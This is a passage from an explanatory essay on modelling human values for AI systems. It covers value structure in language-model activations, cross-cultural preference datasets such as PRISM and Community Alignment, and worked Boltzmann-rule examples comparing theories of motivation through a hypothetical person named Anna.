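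Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did not test this, because their lists contained every value their agents had. In the feed experiments, people with a short list of values gave equality much more weight than people with a long one, which suggests that something similar happens when people set the weights themselves.

### Schwartz's circle inside language models

A language model learns from text that mentions almost everything people care about, so it might supply value labels that a designer forgets. Researchers have therefore begun to study how these models represent values. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers.

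In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, that correspond to Schwartz's ten values. They collected the model's answers to questions from real users, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value, such as benevolence. To find the direction for each value, they took the average activations of the answers that expressed it and subtracted the average of those that did not. They did this once with the model's ordinary answers and once with answers it gave after being told to prioritise the value. Adding either kind of direction to the activations raised the model's score for that value on Schwartz's questionnaire by about two points on a six-point scale.

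For each value, the researchers then extracted what the two directions had in common. Two principal components explained 72.5% of the variance among these ten shared directions, compared with the 22% they would have explained if the ten had been equally long and at right angles to each other. The shared directions therefore lie fairly close to a plane, as they would have to if they formed a circle.

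A flat arrangement could be an ellipse or a few clusters of points rather than a circle, so Han and colleagues compared the arrangement with Schwartz's circle. It matched well for the four higher-order groups (an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7) and better than chance for the ten separate values. The differences between the ordinary and the prompted directions did not form the circle.

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether values that are close on Schwartz's circle also have similar directions in the model. They used twenty values, Schwartz's nineteen plus objectivity. The highest rank correlation was 0.51, in a version of Qwen3.5-9B not yet trained to follow instructions. It fell to 0.33 in the version with that training. Larger models in the same family usually matched the circle better.

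The result also depends heavily on how researchers find the directions. Methods that compare activations, like the one Han and colleagues used, recovered some of the circle. Other methods search for the change that most strongly pushes the model towards the desired answers. These methods changed the answers about as well, but their directions did not significantly match the circle. So a model can express more benevolence without a corresponding change in how it treats neighbouring values.

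When the directions did match the circle, pushing a model towards one value also tended to push it towards compatible values and away from opposing ones. An assistant adjusted to respect Anna's love of tradition might therefore be less likely to suggest the cheap flight to Peru, even if she would enjoy the trip.

### Why a circle in a model is weak evidence about people

Language models learn from what people write. If human motives form a circle, people will tend to write about compatible values together and opposing values as alternatives. But they might write the same way if they had merely learned from parents, schools and churches which values are supposed to go together. We should expect a circle in the model under either explanation, so finding a circle gives us no reason to prefer either explanation.

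The finding shows that text carries some of the structure, which is useful to an AI that has to interpret what people say about their values. It also counts slightly against the idea that the circle is only a product of rating scales. But the studies were not independent of Schwartz's theory, because the researchers chose his values as their labels and the models' training text very probably included descriptions of the theory.

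The methods may also have contributed to the pattern. Abootorabi and colleagues used many arguments that were labelled with several values, so neighbouring values could share examples. The correlations fell when they favoured arguments with a single label, but remained significant. The researchers also subtracted the average direction from all twenty directions, which helps to create opposites, just as centring questionnaire answers does.

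The text also doesn't represent humanity evenly. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that language models disproportionately reflect Western values, and in surveys the circle tends to fit richer countries better. A model might therefore misread Kwame by assuming that his values fit together like an Austrian's.

### People and models sorting the same statements

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared language models directly with people. They asked 35 people living in 22 countries to sort 140 statements about moral values into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each end column held only eight statements, so people could not rate everything as important. Twelve models ranked the same statements, ten times at each of two randomness settings, and software put the rankings into the same columns.

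The people's answers fell into three broad viewpoints, which the researchers named empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. They used these to build a map of how the statements relate to each other, then compared it with a map for each model. On two measures where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match, the best results were 0.37 and 0.18. Newer models did not consistently do better than older ones.

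This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the human map comes from differences between people, while a model's map comes from differences between its own repeated attempts, and there is little reason for the two to show the same pattern. Some models produced the same ranking every time, so they had no map. But the match was also weak when the researchers compared each model's average ranking with the human viewpoints. Even for the closest viewpoint, the correlation was typically about 0.14 and never above 0.33.

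The rankings also depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. When the researchers rephrased them for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its old and new average rankings was only 0.10 at one randomness setting and 0.30 at the other. So an assistant that relies on a language model to rank what matters to Anna should word the question in several ways before acting on the answer.

These results are consistent with the studies that found a circle, because a model may represent ambition and kindness as opposites and still rank them differently from most people.

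### Asking people in many countries what they prefer

Researchers can ask people to judge chatbots' answers instead of relying on text. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first described their values and what they wanted from an AI, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Some of these conversations were about their values or controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers from 1 to 100.

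Nearly all participants wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers. They disagreed much more about whether a model should fit their values, rating the importance of this at 54 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. Model rankings also varied by region, with one model seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall and another seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this variation is noise, because the rankings were unstable even in random samples of 100 people. Among Americans, the most popular model was the favourite in only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared.

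*PRISM-X* (2026) uses the same data to study personalised models, because few other datasets link people's ratings to detailed profiles. However, all participants spoke English, and most were white, Western and well educated.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They focused on two dimensions that account for many of the differences in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the second from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. For everyday requests, such as travel advice, participants chose among answers reflecting each end of a dimension, a balanced answer and a language model's default answer.

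In all five countries, the average preference was close to balanced, but each of the four possible combinations had many supporters. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all favoured reason and autonomy, and their answers covered the preferences of only 41% of people. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional answers. GPT-4o classified the answers and made some mistakes, so the 41% is approximate.

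### When nobody offers the right answer

Narrow answers also limit what an AI can learn from people's choices. When the researchers asked a model for four answers to the same request, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer. Suppose Anna asks for comfort after her grandfather's death, and none of the four answers mentions faith. Under the Boltzmann rule, a feature that is the same in every option adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out. Her choice would therefore be consistent with any weight on faith, even if the learner had a label for faith.

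The researchers got more varied answers by asking one model to write four at once that represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. They then trained models to favour one end of a dimension, with GPT-4o choosing the preferred answers. Training on ordinary answers had almost no effect, even when those answers came from 21 different models. Models trained on the more varied answers usually beat their original versions in 70 to 90% of comparisons.

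With this method, Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid participants from the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For over 2,500 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, which makes the dataset much better than PRISM for studying disagreement. However, it covers far fewer countries.

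To reach more countries, Agarwal and colleagues turned existing surveys into training data. They took the answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries and had language models write roughly 500,000 realistic dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted a person's answers and one that did not. They used only survey questions about what people ought to do and left out those about personal practices, such as how often someone attends religious services, so a model trained on this data will learn people's stated ideals but not how far they live up to them.

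The researchers trained a separate model for each of five countries. Each model moved closer to its country's profile in a different survey, reducing the error by 16% (Japan) to 28% (India). People in India and Japan usually found the new answers more typical of their country than the original model's, while the result for Brazil was not statistically significant. But the five models were still much more alike than the countries are, with only about 18% of the variation found between the countries' profiles.

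Using all of a person's survey answers, a computer could identify which of the five countries they came from with 89% accuracy. Most variation in preferences can still lie within countries, as the earlier finding showed, because many small differences between countries can together reveal where someone lives even if each is almost useless for predicting what that person wants. An assistant that assumed Anna held her country's average values would be stereotyping her, as Agarwal and colleagues warn.

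Anna's own explanation would be more useful. If she tells her assistant that she takes the motorway for the view of the sea, it can stop trying to save her fuel. In 44% of the Community Alignment comparisons, people wrote down why they preferred an answer, and such comments can reveal considerations missing from a designer's list.

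## The same behaviour interpreted under each theory

Before Anna explains herself, an assistant has only her behaviour and the theory of motivation that its designer chose. Comparing three hypothetical learners, each assuming a different theory, shows how much that choice matters. They first meet Anna when she gives up a free Saturday to nurse a sick aunt. Each has to predict whether she will later help strangers when no one is watching and at some inconvenience to herself, for example by spending an hour picking broken glass out of the sand on an empty beach.

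One learner assumes a single drive for power, another assumes Kenrick's seven social motives, and a third assumes Schwartz's circle of values. All three use the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, so each assumes Anna chooses an option worth R more than the alternative with probability 1/(1 + exp(−R)). The numbers are illustrative.

### One Saturday, three predictions

The designer of the single-drive learner has to decide how much power each act brings. Nursing counts as one unit gained, because the aunt and the rest of the family may return the favour. Unseen help counts as one unit lost, because it takes time and nobody will return the favour. The learner starts with two equally likely weights for how much Anna wants power.

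| Weight on power | Chance that she nurses her aunt | Probability of this weight after Saturday | Chance that she helps strangers unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 43% | 45% |
| 1 | 73% | 57% | 27% |

Before Saturday, the learner's prediction for unseen help is the average of the last column, 36%. Nursing is more likely under the higher weight, so the probability of that weight rises to 0.73/(0.55 + 0.73) = 57%. The new prediction is 0.43 × 45% + 0.57 × 27%, or 35%, so Anna's kindness to her aunt has slightly lowered the learner's estimate that she would help someone else unseen.

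The learner with seven motives starts with the same two possible weights, but applies them to kin care. After Saturday, it raises the chance that Anna will nurse a relative next time from 64% to 65%. Cleaning the beach scores 0 on all seven motives, and so does staying at home, because free time is not on the list. The two options therefore have equal reward, so the predicted chance that Anna will clean the beach is 50% both before and after Saturday, and would stay at 50% however many relatives she nursed.

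The circle learner has a feature for strangers, universalism. We assume that for someone with average universalism, the good done to strangers balances the drawbacks of helping, so the prediction starts at 50%. We also assume that each extra standard deviation of universalism adds one unit of reward. After Saturday, the learner raises its estimate of Anna's benevolence by 0.5 standard deviations. If benevolence and universalism correlate at 0.7, its estimate of her universalism rises by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 standard deviations. The prediction becomes 1/(1 + exp(−0.35)), or about 59%.

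That increase is probably too large for one Saturday, because a single act is weak evidence of a person's values. If the correlation between the two values were 0.3 instead of 0.7, the prediction would reach only 54%.

The gap between the learners could grow with more evidence, even if both observed the same Saturdays. If Anna nursed her aunt so often that the single-drive learner put all its probability on the higher weight, its prediction for the beach would fall to 27%. A circle learner that came to place her benevolence two standard deviations above average would predict 80%.

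### The reply from reciprocity and reputation

A defender of the evolutionary theories could object that the designers scored unseen help wrongly. If unseen help counted as one unit of power gained, the single-drive learner's prediction would rise from 64% to 65% instead of falling. Evolutionary theorists have two standard explanations of how helping people outside the family can benefit the helper.

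In direct reciprocity, I help you and you later help me. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players earn €3 each if both cooperate and €1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns €5 and the other player earns nothing. In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does.

Now suppose that each round is followed by another with probability δ, and that a cheated player never cooperates again. Someone who always cooperates with such a player earns 3/(1 − δ) on average, while someone who always defects earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting if δ is at least one half. Anna will almost certainly see her aunt again. But people who walk barefoot on the beach will never know whose favour to return, so for them δ is effectively zero.

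The other explanation is indirect reciprocity, in which people with a good reputation get help from third parties. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) points out that this requires people to observe and judge one another's behaviour.

Yet people do help in such conditions. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of travellers who tip in restaurants they will never visit again. It also describes the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split real money with an anonymous stranger and often gives some away. *Why humans might help strangers* adds charitable donations to people the donor will never meet.

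Some theorists explain this by group selection, acting on genes or on culture, and conclude that much human cooperation depends on the norms of a particular culture. Tooby and Cosmides argue that generosity evolved because people can rarely be sure that an encounter is a one-off. A learner that assumes the first explanation should study the norms where Anna lives, while one that assumes the second should look for signs that she might meet the person again.

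On either account, though, people could have a motive to help strangers even when they can get nothing in return, and a designer who accepts this should add that motive to the learner's list. The reply therefore supports evolution as an explanation of generosity, but not the two lists of motives that failed to predict it.

### How many things people want for their own sake

A formula from de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes it possible to state the dispute between the theories exactly. The total value that a person places on an outcome o is:

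V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x1) + Impact(o, x2) + ... + Impact(o, xn)

Here r(o) is the outcome's intrinsic value, and each impact measures how much o improves or worsens the person's prospects for some other outcome x, according to the person's own beliefs:

Impact(o, x) = [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)]

De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 10 units to her, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. If she sees no intrinsic value in being vaccinated, the vaccine is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units to her. If she learned she was already immune, its value would drop to zero, although she would want to avoid flu as much as ever.

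The theories differ on how many outcomes have an r(o) above zero. On Watson's theory, only power does, and everything else Anna wants gets its value from its effect on power. Kenrick's list of social motives implies about seven. Schwartz's list of values implies ten or nineteen, although people may hold some of those values partly as means to others. On shard theory, the number could be very large and differ from person to person. Self-determination theory is mostly about what people need, which is a separate question.

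De Font-Reaulx uses the formula to address what the paper calls the value generalization problem, which is that people never get to show how they feel about most outcomes. We can infer that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, without seeing the cousin react to one, from values the cousin almost certainly has, such as health. In the same way, an AI that sees Miriam get vaccinated could infer that she wants to avoid flu, and therefore that she would rather not sit beside a coughing colleague. A standard inverse reinforcement learner might instead conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and learn nothing about whether she minds sitting beside the colleague.

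The circle learner also infers one value from another, but it relies on the two tending to go together across a population, while de Font-Reaulx's method relies on how they are connected in one person's mind. If Anna nursed her aunt because she can't bear to see anyone suffer, she will probably care about people cutting their feet on the beach. If she did it because her aunt brought her up, we can infer little about how much she cares about strangers.

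De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are much more predictable than AI researchers tend to assume. This is convincing for scorpions and global catastrophes, which threaten nearly everything that anyone could want, so almost any theory correctly predicts that people want to avoid them. It is less convincing in the beach example, because working out what Anna wants there requires knowing which outcomes she values intrinsically, and the formula doesn't specify them. The formula also doesn't settle what an AI should do when someone's desires depend on false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx asks, for example, whether an AI should help someone smoke if they wouldn't want to once they knew the risks.

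### Which changes would settle it

The learner can infer from Anna's choices at most the total value she places on each option, not what makes up that total. Suppose her aunt's comfort is worth 2 units to her and nursing raises its probability from 40% to 90%. Nursing is then worth 1 unit. It would also be worth 1 unit if Anna cared only about her family's good opinion, valued that at 2 units and believed that nursing raised its probability by the same amount. Or she might value being the one who cares for her aunt at 1 unit, whatever the result. The learner could watch her every Saturday for a year and still be unable to tell which of these three explanations is right.

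A change of circumstances can distinguish the motives by removing one of the impacts, as immunity removes one of the vaccine's. The table shows what Anna would do if she had only one of the three motives.

| Change | She wants her aunt to be comfortable | She wants her family's good opinion | She values doing the caring herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| An excellent nurse can come instead, but the family would still admire Anna for going | Stays at home | Goes | Goes |
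| The family will never find out whether she went | Goes | Stays at home | Goes |

In real life, several things usually change at once. If Anna doubts that the nurse is any good, she may go for the sake of her aunt's comfort, and the learner will misread her unless it knows about her doubts. Habit can also delay changes in her behaviour. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people can store the results of past decisions and act on them without weighing their values again. Anna might therefore keep going for weeks after her reason has disappeared, so her behaviour after several months is better evidence than her behaviour on the first Saturday.

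Even a perfect set of such changes would help only a learner that already had a reasonable model of Anna's planner, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers her behaviour in every possible situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality could supply this model. It treats many human errors as results of using limited time and attention sensibly, so a learner would give more weight to choices made after longer thought. They say only that this may avoid the problem. Resource rationality is also an additional assumption about people, which the learner could not get from watching them.

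### Robots that learn less when nothing fits

A learner with the wrong theory would do less damage if it noticed that the theory was failing. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives this ability to a robot arm that carries a cup to a table while a person corrects it by pushing. Suppose the person pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot's only feature is the distance to the table. The push also happens to lower the arm slightly, so an ordinary learner concludes that the person wants the cup nearer the table.

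Bobu and colleagues' robot first calculates the gentlest push that would have lowered the arm by the same amount. Someone who wanted the cup lower would have pushed roughly straight down. If the actual push took much more effort than necessary, the person probably wanted something else. The robot expresses this as an estimate of β, the consistency parameter in the Boltzmann rule, which most learners fix in advance:

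β = k / [2 × (actual effort − least effort)]

Effort is the squared size of the push, and k is the number of dimensions in which the robot can act. β is 3.5 when k is 7, the actual effort is 10 and the least effort is 9. If the least effort is only 1, β falls to about 0.4. The robot has learned from recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew how likely a push with a given β is to concern a feature on its list. The lower this probability is, the less the robot changes its weights, and if it is zero, the robot doesn't change them.

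Twelve people tried the robot on four tasks. In two tasks, they had to correct a feature that was in the robot's model, and in the other two, a feature that was missing from it. When the feature was missing, the cautious robot ended up significantly closer to the desired path than a robot that learned from every push. There was no significant difference when the feature was in the model. Participants also reported less unwanted learning from the cautious robot. They did not feel that it understood them better, which makes sense because a robot that ignores a push still hasn't learned what the person wanted. The study was small, and ten participants had technical backgrounds.

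*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) later found a more serious limit. Twelve people guided the robot's arm through the whole movement, and the robot's possible explanations were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, the robot usually had low confidence in every explanation, as it should. But from another starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot then concluded with high confidence that people were protecting the laptop.

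Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem. The more hypotheses a learner has, the more likely a wrong one is to fit, and only plentiful and varied evidence can expose it. Their method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

The single-drive learner has both the strength and the weakness. Suppose Anna nurses her aunt on 73% of occasions and helps strangers when no one is watching on 73% of occasions. The learner needs a weight of 1 on power to explain the nursing and −1 to explain the help to strangers. If it sees equal numbers of each occasion, the best single weight is 0, which makes Anna appear to act at random. That would be a clear warning, but it disappears if the learner can also adjust the beliefs it attributes to Anna, as it did with her Sunday visits.

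### Keeping several theories at once

Another option is to keep all three learners and give each a weight. If the weights start equal, the combined prediction after Anna's Saturday is the average of 35%, 50% and 59%, or 48%. When Anna then helps a stranger with no one watching, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that theory gave the act. The table shows the weights if the three predictions stay fixed.

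| Theory | Weight at first | After one act of unseen help | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single drive | 33% | 24% | 5% |
| Seven motives | 33% | 35% | 29% |
| Circle | 33% | 41% | 66% |

Combining the three theories' predictions works better than committing to one theory, because a bad initial choice does less harm. But the combined prediction cannot exceed the highest of the three. If Anna helped strangers on every occasion, it would level off at 59% unless the learners updated their own estimates. A designer should therefore combine the weights with a check like Bobu and colleagues', so that the system can detect when even the theory with the most weight fits badly.

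The weights also reflect only how well each theory predicts Anna's behaviour, so they can't distinguish between theories that make the same predictions about her Saturdays but recommend different kinds of help. In such cases, the assistant should ask Anna before acting.

### Kinds of value

All these learners put everything Anna wants on one scale. Geoffrey Miller, the critic of shard theory, argued against this in a September 2022 post on the heterogeneity of human value types. In standard utility theory, a Muslim's refusal to eat pork is the same kind of thing as a preference for one flavour of jelly bean, and the theory hardly distinguishes someone who is vegan for ethical reasons from someone who is vegan for health.

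Miller argues that the kind of value helps to predict whether people will compromise on it, report it honestly or change it over time. People readily trade one film or hotel for another but may refuse to trade a wedding vow for anything. They have little reason to lie about wanting an aisle seat but more reason to exaggerate their political or religious devotion. Some tastes settle in childhood, while others keep changing. An AI that could identify the kind of value involved could decide when to offer a compromise, when to trust what people say and when to check whether their preferences have changed.

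Assuming that Anna weighs everything on a single scale could lead an AI to badly mispredict whether she will nurse her aunt. Suppose nursing is worth 1 unit more to her than staying at home, and each €100 is worth 0.5. Under the Boltzmann rule, the chance that she nurses her aunt would fall from 73% to 38% if she were paid €300 to stay at home. But if she regards nursing her aunt as a duty, the money may make no difference, and the offer may insult her.

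Miller considers the objection that a powerful AI could discover the kinds of value from an enormous record of human behaviour. He accepts that this may be possible in principle but asks how people would know whether the AI had got them right. That is a good question, but a list drawn up by psychologists could also be wrong.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and question whether people always have a single ranking of their options. Their example is someone choosing between risking severe poverty in a democratic country and living securely in a country without political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equal. No utility function can represent that combination.

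Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. First, Anna judges each option separately by each of her values, so nursing rates well on kindness and badly on rest. She then compares these judgements as far as she can, and may decide that kindness comes first this weekend or find that she can't rank the two. Finally, she chooses. An AI could try to infer all three stages from her choices, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that choices reveal enough about what her values mean to her. Even "helpful" is hard to turn into a feature, since judging whether an act is helpful involves working out what the other person was trying to do.

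### Asking people for their reasons

If people's choices don't reveal their reasons, an AI can ask for them. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a way of doing this on a large scale. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and do not regard as merely instrumental. For someone picking a restaurant for catching up with an old friend, whether it is open is only instrumental, but whether it is quiet enough for an intimate talk reflects something the person cares about.

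In their trial, 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, each considered how a chatbot should answer a difficult question. One of the three questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A GPT-4 interviewer asked participants what they would attend to in such a choice. If someone replied with a slogan, it asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, or when they had last acted on it. It then wrote up the answer as a card the participant could edit.

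GPT-4 then wrote short stories about people who moved from one of these values to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with the PageRank algorithm, which scores a value higher if the values it was judged wiser than had themselves been judged wiser than others.

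About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. On the abortion question, the value most common among women who had had or considered an abortion rose in the ranking as more people took part, even though the researchers had not set the system to give these women extra weight. This suggests that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance.

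The trial is weaker evidence about what motivates people. Participants may have found GPT-4's stories persuasive because they were well written, a bias that Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. Approving of a card straight after writing it also doesn't show that someone lives by it. And because the interviewer filters out instrumental criteria, a wish to impress the family would not appear on Anna's card even if it was why she got up on Saturday. That filter suits an assistant meant to serve her values, but not one that has to predict her behaviour.

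Asking people about their values also requires a theory. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that one could ask a person to make infinitely many comparisons. To find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer has to ask about situations such as telling a truth that will hurt, and choosing those situations requires some idea of what integrity is. The paper argues that AI systems should use "thick" models, which represent why people hold their values and how those values support each other. It describes this work as still mostly theoretical.

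Asking Anna why she went could still teach the learner more than observing her over many Saturdays. If she says she went because her aunt was frightened of being alone, the learner has some reason to expect her to be kind to frightened strangers. It has much less reason to expect this if she says her aunt looked after her as a child. Either answer might be incomplete or flattering, so the learner should treat it as a hypothesis and test it against what she does when the circumstances change.

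### The theories side by side

The table includes the theories that made no prediction about Anna's Saturday.

| Theory | Features | Best evidence | Worst gap | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single drive for power | Access to resources and security | Status affects happiness and health, though as one motive among several | It rules out almost no behaviour | Treats kindness as an investment |
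| Evolved social motives | Seven motives, including status and kin care | In 42 countries, people rated family care above status | Concern for strangers, curiosity and autonomy | Treats a gift to strangers as a mistake |
| Emotions shared with other mammals | Seven systems, including fear, care and play | Stimulating parts of the brain makes animals attack, freeze or explore | Religion and other products of culture | Comforts people instead of respecting their duties |
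| Evolved moral intuitions | Widely shared rules, such as returning favours | In 60 societies, 961 of 962 recorded judgements favoured cooperative behaviour | How much each rule matters to a person | Treats an unusual priority as a lapse |
| Schwartz's basic values | Ten or nineteen values in a circle | Pooled answers from 49 cultural groups followed the predicted order | Motives that people do not endorse | Takes support for one value as rejection of its opposite |
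| Psychological needs | Autonomy, competence and relatedness | In four countries, links with well-being hardly depended on wanting the need met | How to weigh needs against wants | Overrules people for their own good |
| Goals from ordinary language | Four broad dimensions of goals | People's ratings of 1,060 English words | Goals that everyone shares to the same degree | Overlooks goals that few words describe |
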